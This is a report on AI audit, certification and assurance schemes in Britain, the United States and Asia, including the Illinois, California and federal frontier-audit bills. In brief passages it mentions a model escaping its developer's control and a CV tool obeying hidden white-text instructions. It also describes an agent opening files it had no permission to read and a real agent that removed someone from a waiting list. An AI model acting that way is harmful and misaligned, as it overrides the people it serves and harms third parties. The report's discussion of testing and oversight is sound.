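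For individuals, the government distinguishes certification from registration. In certification, people develop their knowledge and earn a certificate. In registration, an authority checks their existing skills against a professional standard. The government suggests starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which wrote a general standard of competence for security professionals and then added specialisms. But the government thought it was too early for a regulated professional body.

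One advantage of starting with people is that a qualified auditor can quickly adopt a better test without anyone reissuing a certificate. The shortage of standards is still a problem, though, because an examiner also needs to know what a good bias audit is. A voluntary code of ethics will have limited force until there is a register from which bad auditors can be removed.

### The consortium and a new government

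The government launched the consortium on 9 June 2026 in partnership with BCS, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Under the roadmap, the partner leads the consortium with government support. Members were to include professional bodies and organisations from Britain's system of standards and accreditation. The consortium is to write the code of ethics and skills framework and map what information assurers need. Only then would it work towards certifying or registering professionals. BCS is leading work towards registration, a policy it had already called for.

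Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister within weeks and reshuffled the cabinet on 20 July. His government has kept the general aim of helping British AI companies grow. Woollacott (2026), in *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*, reports on one such effort from September.

It has also endorsed independent checks, at least for the most capable models. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a statement of 30 November, lists four safeguards that Burnham wants other countries to agree to, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham offered developers the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Budget provided £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered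 cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

The statement mentions neither the consortium nor the innovation fund. The main assessor in it is a public institute that studies the most advanced models, whereas the roadmap was about private firms checking all kinds of AI.

### What BSI's product testing covers

BSI sells tests of AI systems as well as certificates for the companies that make them. Its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service assesses a system's algorithms, models and data, and offers independent verification that the system performs as intended. This service is more relevant to an employer's questions about the CV tool than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is, because it examines the tool itself.

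The UK government uses the service to illustrate how a method could be certified. BSI measures bias with techniques set out in ISO/IEC 24027, so another tester could repeat the work and compare results. A future certificate could confirm that a testing firm applies those techniques properly. It would cover only the firm's method, so a tool could still do badly in a test the firm had carried out perfectly.

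A standard way to measure bias doesn't set a pass mark either, so an employer would still need to ask which claim BSI had tested and what ratio it had measured.

### Certifying AI products for schools

The roadmap did not cover product certification, but the government may soon provide it for schools. The Department for Education's consultation, "Introducing an EdTech and AI product safety certification scheme", opened on 10 November 2026 and runs until 4 February 2027. The scheme would apply in England.

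*DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools, software for pupils with special educational needs and school record systems. Companies would have to design their products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) adds that web filters are included and that certification will focus on whether products meet safety requirements. A certificate for an AI tutor may therefore give a head teacher little evidence of whether pupils learn from the tool.

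The department already has voluntary standards for these products. The UK government's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out what AI products for schools should do to count as safe, and an update in January 2026 added standards on subjects such as cognitive development. According to an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, officials encouraged companies to comply and were considering a consultation on certification. The 5Rights Foundation, a campaign group, criticised the government in *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* for rejecting schools bill amendments that would have led to clear standards for classroom technology. The consultation now takes up the idea of certification.

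Lucas reports that the plan for a scheme followed an investigation by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which found recurring compliance gaps among education technology companies. Data protection law already bound these companies, but that evidently wasn't enough when schools had no easy way to check whether a supplier was complying.

The department would run the scheme itself, although under the roadmap's approach private assurers would normally do this. The usefulness of its certificates will depend on what it checks. In evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argued that existing certification of education technology relies heavily on vendors' documents, with little independent verification of how products behave. For example, the maker of an AI tutor could submit a policy against encouraging children to depend emotionally on the tutor. To find out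 whether the tutor follows that policy, a tester might have to pose as a lonely twelve-year-old and talk to it every evening for a fortnight.

Participation would be voluntary at first, but ministers say they may make it a legal requirement if too few companies take part.

### Whether the weakest firms will pay for a check

In theory, a voluntary market can expose bad products without any such requirement. Suppose five vendors sell CV tools with shortlisting ratios of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, and an honest audit is cheap. The best vendor buys one and publishes the result. Employers who know the range of tools on sale would then expect an unaudited tool to have a ratio of about 0.81, the average of the other four. The vendor at 0.90 is above that average, so it gets audited too. The average of the remaining three is 0.78, so the vendor at 0.85 follows, and then the one at 0.80. Only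 the worst tool is left without an audit, and employers can guess that it has the lowest ratio.

This works only if employers treat a missing audit as a bad sign, and many may not know such audits exist. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. DSIT also found that most assurance customers want to protect their reputation, so a little-known vendor has less reason to buy assurance. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports limited demand even in those sectors, where mistakes can be deadly.

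The worst vendor can also look for a lenient auditor. Members of the public told DSIT's researchers that they judge technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and many would see no difference between a strict mark and an easy one. Better-qualified auditors would help with this problem, but not with vendors that never hire an auditor.

There is a further weakness in hiring, because the applicants whom a bad tool harms don't choose it and can't switch to another vendor.

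The best argument for the British approach is that a voluntary market gives auditors time to try out methods on willing customers. If Parliament required every AI vendor to buy an audit now, Britain would face the same shortage of assessors and pass marks as the EU, and many vendors would buy the cheapest report that satisfied the law. That is a good reason to delay a general audit requirement, but a weaker one in fields such as hiring, where the government could settle what a bias audit must measure before requiring one.

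British demand for AI assurance already depends partly on foreign laws. DSIT cites a study by a group of UK regulators which suggests that more customers are looking to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they seek assurance. The government could also create demand through its own purchasing. In 2024 DSIT planned to make AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire about how a company manages its AI, part of public procurement. Suppliers would then have a reason to fill it in, though they would be assessing themselves.

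The schools proposal goes further by leaving open the option of making certification compulsory. Its success may depend on how ministers measure uptake. If the largest suppliers join, most pupils could soon be using certified products. Uptake would then look high even if a small company with an untested chatbot stayed out. To find the weakest products, the department would need to count the uncertified products that schools still use.

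## The United States: state audit laws, federal bills and private certificates

The United States has no general AI law either, but Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it, the first such law in the country, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and Virginia passed laws on AI auditors this year, and members of Congress have proposed licensing them. Companies can also buy private certificates, one of which is linked to insurance.

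None of the new state laws requires anyone to audit the CV tool, but New York City has had a law on bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on the framework and related disclosures.

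A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The CV vendor's supplier could therefore pass its audit even if its model ranks women unfairly.

The company chooses its own risk thresholds. One developer might promise to delay any model that gives novices real help with making a pathogen, while another promises only that senior managers will meet to discuss such a model. Both could pass the audit if they kept their promises. Auditors must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and if they find that it has departed from the rules, they must explain how and why. The audit also covers the safety summaries the company publishes with each new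 model, so an auditor could find that a summary left out a worrying test result.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may forbid copying or note-taking and insist that auditors read the material on its premises. The law doesn't mention letting auditors run a model with its safeguards removed, which even the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels includes. A company could argue that a live model isn't among the "materials" an auditor needs.

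Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including access to people with expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, though few exist for this kind of work. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications and the content of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns. They also postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028.

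Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

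A bad audit doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and roughly what a level 2 audit might cost. The penalty for breaking a framework also gives companies a reason to promise little in it. Publication is probably a stronger incentive than the penalty, since customers, journalists and the attorney general will be able to read that a company broke its framework.

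### California's standards and register

California has taken the opposite approach, setting rules for auditors without making anyone hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) specifically rules out any duty to engage a verifier or undergo an audit, although StateScoop refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

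SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants must submit, how it will judge them and when it will suspend or remove an IVO. Applicants will have to describe the tests and methods they propose to use. IVOs may charge the companies they assess a market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law sets no deadline for recognising the first IVO.

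The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers would benefit from easy ones.

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers much more reason to seek certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that private bodies would have certified AI models. If someone then sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. Developers would also have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

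The idea came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs and that California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If an employer has the CV tool tested only for its own information, the tester probably won't have to register.

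Auditors will have to tell the state which standards they use and what evidence supports any claims about their methods' accuracy. Their reports must describe the audit's limits, including any information they couldn't get. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

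The independence rules address the self-review threat by barring auditors from evaluating anything they materially designed, developed or operated for the client. However, AB 1405 requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, ways to fix the problems they find, so an auditor who returns the following year may end up judging its own advice. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, bars certifiers from recommending specific solutions.

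Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or discussing a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. People who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must still wait 12 months after leaving the client before they can audit it.

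Licensed accountants have an easier route because they count as meeting the rules on independence and report content if they follow their profession's own standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The profession's standards cover conflicts of interest in detail, but accountants didn't write them with model testing in mind.

Registration won't show that an auditor is competent, because the state doesn't have to examine applicants' skills. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" without objective standards for judging auditors. SB 813 partly addresses this objection, since the state should publish its criteria for IVOs a year before the register opens. But those criteria won't apply to registered auditors who don't seek recognition as IVOs.

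Cost could also be a problem. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The state may set fees high enough to recover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a specialist with ten staff.

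### Virginia's study and progress so far

Virginia hasn't yet decided whether to have IVOs. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), orders a legislative commission to study whether a framework for them is feasible. The commission must consider whether anyone can measure the risks of AI, what standards exist and what the framework would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

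No audit or registration has yet taken place under any of these laws. The first practical step is in Illinois, where from 1 January 2027 large developers must file a statement with the state identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. The first compulsory audits there are at least a year away. Since the framework rules start on the same day as the audit rule, an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors before any state requires them to.

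### Three federal proposals

Congress could change these plans before the first audit in Illinois. Three proposals would create outside checks on frontier developers, but they differ in who controls the auditors and what happens after a bad result.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | IVOs, twice a year | A third party every year, plus IVOs for the very largest developers | Outside evaluators |
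| Who approves the auditor | A federal centre in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Nobody; evaluators need no licence |
| After a bad result | The developer must report hazards, with a $1 million penalty per violation | The IVO sets out corrections and checks whether the developer makes them | The government can block a model if it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
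| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Aims for uniform national standards in place of differing state rules | Overrides some |
| Status | Discussion draft, published in June 2026 | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to committee | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic is revising it |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the bill. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry critics disliked what one called its "aggressive auditing regime" (the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing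 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Fathom supported the bill, arguing in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. Scott Franklin, one of the Republicans, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that the bill would cover only a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone. The bill keeps licensed IVOs, so it may well face some of the objections that industry raised to the June draft.

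The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two size thresholds. A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The bill would cover some young companies that the Illinois law leaves out. For example, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI but had only $100 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act but not under the Illinois law.

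Large developers would hire a third party to check whether they had followed their own published frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their framework and precautions were good enough. This addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which a company could pass simply by keeping undemanding promises.

But the definition of "good enough" is hard to apply. A developer must reduce catastrophic risks until the expected benefits of its model outweigh them, given the likelihood and size of both. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, with no reliable figure for either, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the assessments, which might reduce such disagreements.

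The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be strict. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the required level of safety, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But the threat of revocation depends on someone discovering that a model falls short, and a model could have inadequate safeguards for years without causing a catastrophe.

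Anthropic's draft would leave more of the system to developers and the courts. Politico published it on 16 October 2026 after Anthropic circulated it privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Without licensing for evaluators, developers could start hiring them sooner, but customers would have to judge for themselves whether an evaluator was competent.

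None of the three is close to becoming law. By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two House committees. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In June the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary created the centre in its current form, so without a law a later secretary could close it, which would be a problem if it were licensing auditors.

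The dispute over state law matters most for Illinois. A three-year freeze starting in 2027 could cancel the first two or three rounds of audits there. Illinois has also planned for a federal law as strict as its own. If the state recognises the federal rules as equivalent, including on independent audits, a developer may comply with those instead and avoid being audited twice for the same purpose.

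### The NIST framework as borrowed criteria

Auditors under any of these laws will need criteria, and many will borrow from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: governing (setting policies and assigning responsibilities), mapping a system's uses and possible harms, measuring its performance and risks, and managing the risks found. Measuring, for instance, includes evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results.

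The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that helped shape the Illinois and California laws, says state legislators use NIST's framework as their baseline. It also calls it the only generally recognised framework for AI risk, which overlooks ISO/IEC 42001. The laws themselves give NIST a smaller role. AB 1405 lists it among the organisations whose standards an auditor might cite, along with ISO and professional accountancy bodies. The Illinois law requires companies to explain how they incorporate national and international standards but doesn't say which ones. Texas's 2025 AI law goes further. A company that finds a violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

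The framework is useful for deciding what to look at, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it sets no pass mark. NIST doesn't certify companies against it, so a vendor that calls itself "NIST certified" for AI is misusing the name. An auditor who reports that a company "follows the NIST framework" needs to say which parts they checked and what result they counted as acceptable.

### Private certificates

Private organisations offer more specific criteria than NIST does. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that launched it in 2025 and also arranges insurance. AIUC, which sells the certificate, calls it the world's first standard for AI agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

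To get the certificate, a company has to supply policies and records, and put its agent through technical tests. Testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, produce harmful content or misuse the software tools it controls. An outside auditor approved by AIUC reviews the evidence. The first was the certifier Schellman. The certificate lasts a year, and the company has to repeat the main tests every three months. Early holders include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and UiPath, which sells software for automating office work.

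Quarterly tests could catch a harmful change to the CV tool's prompt sooner than yearly visits would. The security tests might reveal that the tool follows instructions hidden in white text on a CV. But an employer would still have to ask whether anyone had compared shortlisting rates for men and women, because an agent that resists attacks can still rank people unfairly. AIUC both writes the standard and approves the auditors, so AIUC-1 doesn't have the same outside supervision as an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

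HITRUST, which began by certifying information security in American healthcare, sells a certificate that covers only the security of AI systems. A company adds up to 44 AI controls to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. An approved outside assessor tests the controls, then HITRUST reviews the assessor's work, which should catch some careless assessments, and decides whether to issue the certificate. HITRUST says that more than 99% of the environments it had certified reported no security breach in 2024. That figure covers its general certificates, not just those for AI, and companies that pay for certification may already have been more careful than others. A hospital could use the AI certificate as evidence that outsiders would struggle to steal patient data from a diagnostic system, but not as evidence that the system's diagnoses are correct.

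The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a two-level scheme called STAR for AI and lists participants in a public register. At level 1, a company answers a questionnaire based on the association's catalogue of 243 AI control objectives, and no outsider audits the answers. At level 2, it also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a third-party certifier, but even level 2 mainly concerns how the company manages its AI. Buyers who see the STAR name should therefore check which level the company holds.

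### Whether insurers will enforce quality

AIUC's business depends on the idea that insurers will demand good audits, because a lenient one could cost them money. In a well-known precedent, American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electric wiring was new and causing fires. The organization's safety mark is still on electrical goods.

Suppose vendors with untested tools have a 2% chance each year of a $3 million discrimination claim, and a strict certificate cuts this to 1%. The expected cost per vendor falls from $60,000 to $30,000 a year. An insurer could give certified vendors a $20,000 discount and still keep $10,000 of the saving. If certification costs less than the discount, vendors will buy it even if no law requires it.

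The insurer first has to know that the certificate halves the risk. With 200 certified and 200 uncertified vendors, it would expect two claims a year from the first group and four from the second, but that difference could easily be due to chance. It would need about 2,300 years of cover in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size by the usual statistical standard. That is more than eleven years of claims from these vendors, who would have replaced their models many times by then. Discrimination claims can also take years to arrive.

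Insurers can act on less evidence than this. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require customers to use multi-factor authentication. But by then they had paid many similar claims and knew how attackers had got in. AI insurers don't yet have a comparable record, so for now a discount for a certificate may reflect the insurer's guess about its value, or a wish to sell the certificate and the policy together.

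Insurers can also decline to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check a customer's AI system. But exclusions could help specialists such as AIUC, because a company whose ordinary policy stops covering AI may agree to testing to get a separate AI policy.

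Insurance is least likely to work for the disasters covered by the Illinois law. Insurers have no past claims to base prices on, and every policy has a maximum payout. An insurer whose maximum is $50 million loses the same amount whether a model causes $50 million of damage or $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests aimed at preventing the larger loss.

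## Singapore, South Korea, Japan and China

Singapore, like Britain, wants companies to hire independent testers, but a government agency there does much more of the organising. The agency writes testing guides and introduces testers to customers, and its subsidiary now accredits the testers. South Korea's new AI law encourages companies to get certified, while Japan publishes guidance for companies to apply on their own. In China, a company needs the state's acceptance before it can open most generative AI services to the public.

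### Singapore

IMDA, the regulator behind the 2025 testing pilot, launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary framework with free testing software. A company can use it to assess its own system or have an outsider do so. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks on a company's processes under 11 principles. Of these checks, 17 concern safety, 15 transparency and only 6 fairness. The evidence is mostly documents. To pass one transparency check, a company only has to produce a policy on communicating with consumers, so the vendor of the CV-ranking tool could pass it even if no applicant had ever received an explanation.

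The software adds technical tests. Its original version could test fairness, explainability and robustness in conventional machine-learning models, and a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on language models. The company gets a summary report, not a certificate. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says there is "no pass or fail", because AI Verify doesn't define ethical standards. If the tool shortlists women at 0.86 times the rate for men, the report can show that figure, but the vendor and its customers have to decide whether it's acceptable.

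The sandbox that followed the pilot has been open since July 2025. As in the pilot, the organisers match companies that have built or deployed generative AI applications with specialist firms, and testing can take up to three months. IMDA doesn't run the tests and sees the results only if a participant asks to share them, according to AI Verify Foundation and IMDA's overview of the sandbox. Participants agree to publish how they chose and ran the tests, but not the scores. AI Verify Foundation also says that taking part doesn't give anyone regulatory approval.

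By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. Two of the 13 were hiring tools, an AI recruitment agent from impress.ai and a feature on the job site Jobstreet that estimates how well a person fits a job. Each tool's case study describes how it was tested, but an employer would have to ask the company that offers it how the tool performed.

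On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the first five firms accredited under the AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The programme assesses the testing firms themselves, through technical, operational and financial evaluations, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), so employers should check that a firm is accredited for the test they want to buy.

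Singapore chose to accredit whole assurance firms using its own guides as criteria, while Britain decided it was too early to do so because there were no agreed standards for the firms' methods. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the scheme's launch, says assessors would check the services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Applying is free, which helps small specialist firms.

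The published criteria also include "a commitment of business activity in Singapore", which has more to do with industrial policy than with competence. They don't include independence from clients, although Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation lets a tester prove its independence, among other things. Four of the first five firms had tested applications in the sandbox, so the foundation was judging firms it had already worked with. It also wants to expand their market. The foundation probably knew their work well, but a separate accreditor would be more convincing.

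The foundation warns customers that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test doesn't cover later changes to the system or problems from connecting it to other companies' software. Both exclusions matter to a CV vendor that rents its model.

Ng also released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which includes the pilot's advice to check an agent's steps as well as its final output. A recruitment agent might open files it had no permission to read and still produce a sensible shortlist, and a tester who looked only at the shortlist would miss that. Ng mentioned a real agent that, when asked to book a gym class, removed another person from the waiting list.

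Companies in Singapore can get a certificate for their management of AI. On 17 February 2025, the Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body, began accepting applications from ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). That programme is separate from the foundation's accreditation of testers, so "accredited in Singapore" can describe either a certifier or a tester.

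### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that significantly affect people's rights through decisions about employment or loans, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The CV tool would almost certainly count. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the duties its vendor would have. These include managing risks, explaining results as far as is technically possible, providing for human oversight and keeping records of its safety measures, but not getting a certificate.

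Article 30, "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (translation from Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), covers certification and lets the ministry support schemes that private bodies run. Companies that provide high-impact AI must try to get certified beforehand, but certification is not required. Public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to certified products. The Act treats assessments of a system's effect on people's rights similarly. They are optional but help a company win government contracts.

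These contracts are probably a stronger incentive than the fines, which are at most 30 million won (about $21,000). The ministry also announced a guidance period before it starts imposing fines. When it published the draft rules in September 2025, it promised advice and financial support for companies seeking certification, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025). Subsidies could help small vendors afford a check, but vendors that don't want one won't apply for them.

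The best-known certificate is the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). In July 2026 the telecoms company KT received one for Mideum K 2.5 Pro, a language model for business customers. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'* (Yun, 2026) describes CAT as a private, self-regulatory scheme. The article's headline says KT passed "continuous verification", which means that TTA had also certified an earlier model in the series, not that it keeps testing the model while customers use it. The article also gives the model's benchmark scores, such as completing about 87% of tasks in a test of working with real systems, but doesn't say whether TTA considered them.

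CAT can also cover an organisation. TTA awarded the first such certificate to the government of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, after reviewing its decision-making, use of data, culture, legal compliance and risk management. DigitalToday reports that TTA used ISO/IEC 38507 as its criteria. That standard gives guidance to an organisation's leaders rather than requirements like those in ISO/IEC 42001, so TTA must have decided for itself what counted as meeting it. The certificate shows that Gyeonggi has a committee and named officials responsible for its AI, but not that any particular system the province uses is accurate.

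DigitalToday and Yun together mention three CAT certificates, but neither gives a total. Alongside TTA's certificates, the Korean Standards Association awards a mark called AI+ to products, including household appliances.

Korean buyers may also come across two official documents that could be mistaken for safety certificates. One is the ministry's confirmation of whether a system is high-impact, which a vendor can request and which only determines which duties apply. The other is an industry association's confirmation that a product uses AI, which identifies the products that public bodies are supposed to consider first when they buy. A draft decree gave the association this role from 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). A CV tool that ranked women unfairly could easily get this second confirmation, because the product only has to use AI.

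### Japan

Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law sets no fines for companies and creates no certificate. The government's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, provides the technical advice. It has published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming, and updated both in March 2025.

The evaluation guide lists ten things to evaluate, among them harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and data quality. For each, it explains what a developer should aim for and suggests what to check. The red-teaming guide describes how a company can plan and carry out an attack on its own system, then report and fix the weaknesses it finds. Both guides are voluntary and are meant mainly for people who develop AI systems or offer them to others.

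Neither guide sets pass marks or leads to a certificate. If the CV vendor advertised that it had "evaluated the tool in line with the AI Safety Institute's guide", that would be the vendor's own declaration. An employer would need to ask for the results and find out who produced them. Japanese companies can get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but an auditor for that standard doesn't check whether a system meets the institute's guide.

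This approach costs companies little and lets the institute revise its advice quickly. But a vendor that follows the guide carefully has no official way to distinguish itself from one that skimmed it.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice this covers chatbots and similar services open to the public, such as a chatbot that gives careers advice to anyone who signs up. The measures exempt companies that don't offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, so a CV tool that only recruiters use would probably fall outside them.

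The provider sends its provincial internet regulator a report on its security assessment, along with its terms of service, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It can do the assessment itself or hire another organisation. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials may also test the model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were testing companies' models on large batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects. A company that builds an application on an already filed model goes through a simpler registration with the provincial office.

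Unlike most of the schemes described so far, this one has numerical pass marks. China's cybersecurity standards committee set them in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025 and kept the same method of fixed question banks and minimum scores. The main tests in the 2024 document were these:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
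|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that might produce harmful content | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Ordinary questions it should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

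The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, as well as gender and health.

The harmful content falls into 31 types. Eight concern politics or public order, including content that undermines national unity or the socialist system. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of privacy, copyright and business ethics, and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy is essential.

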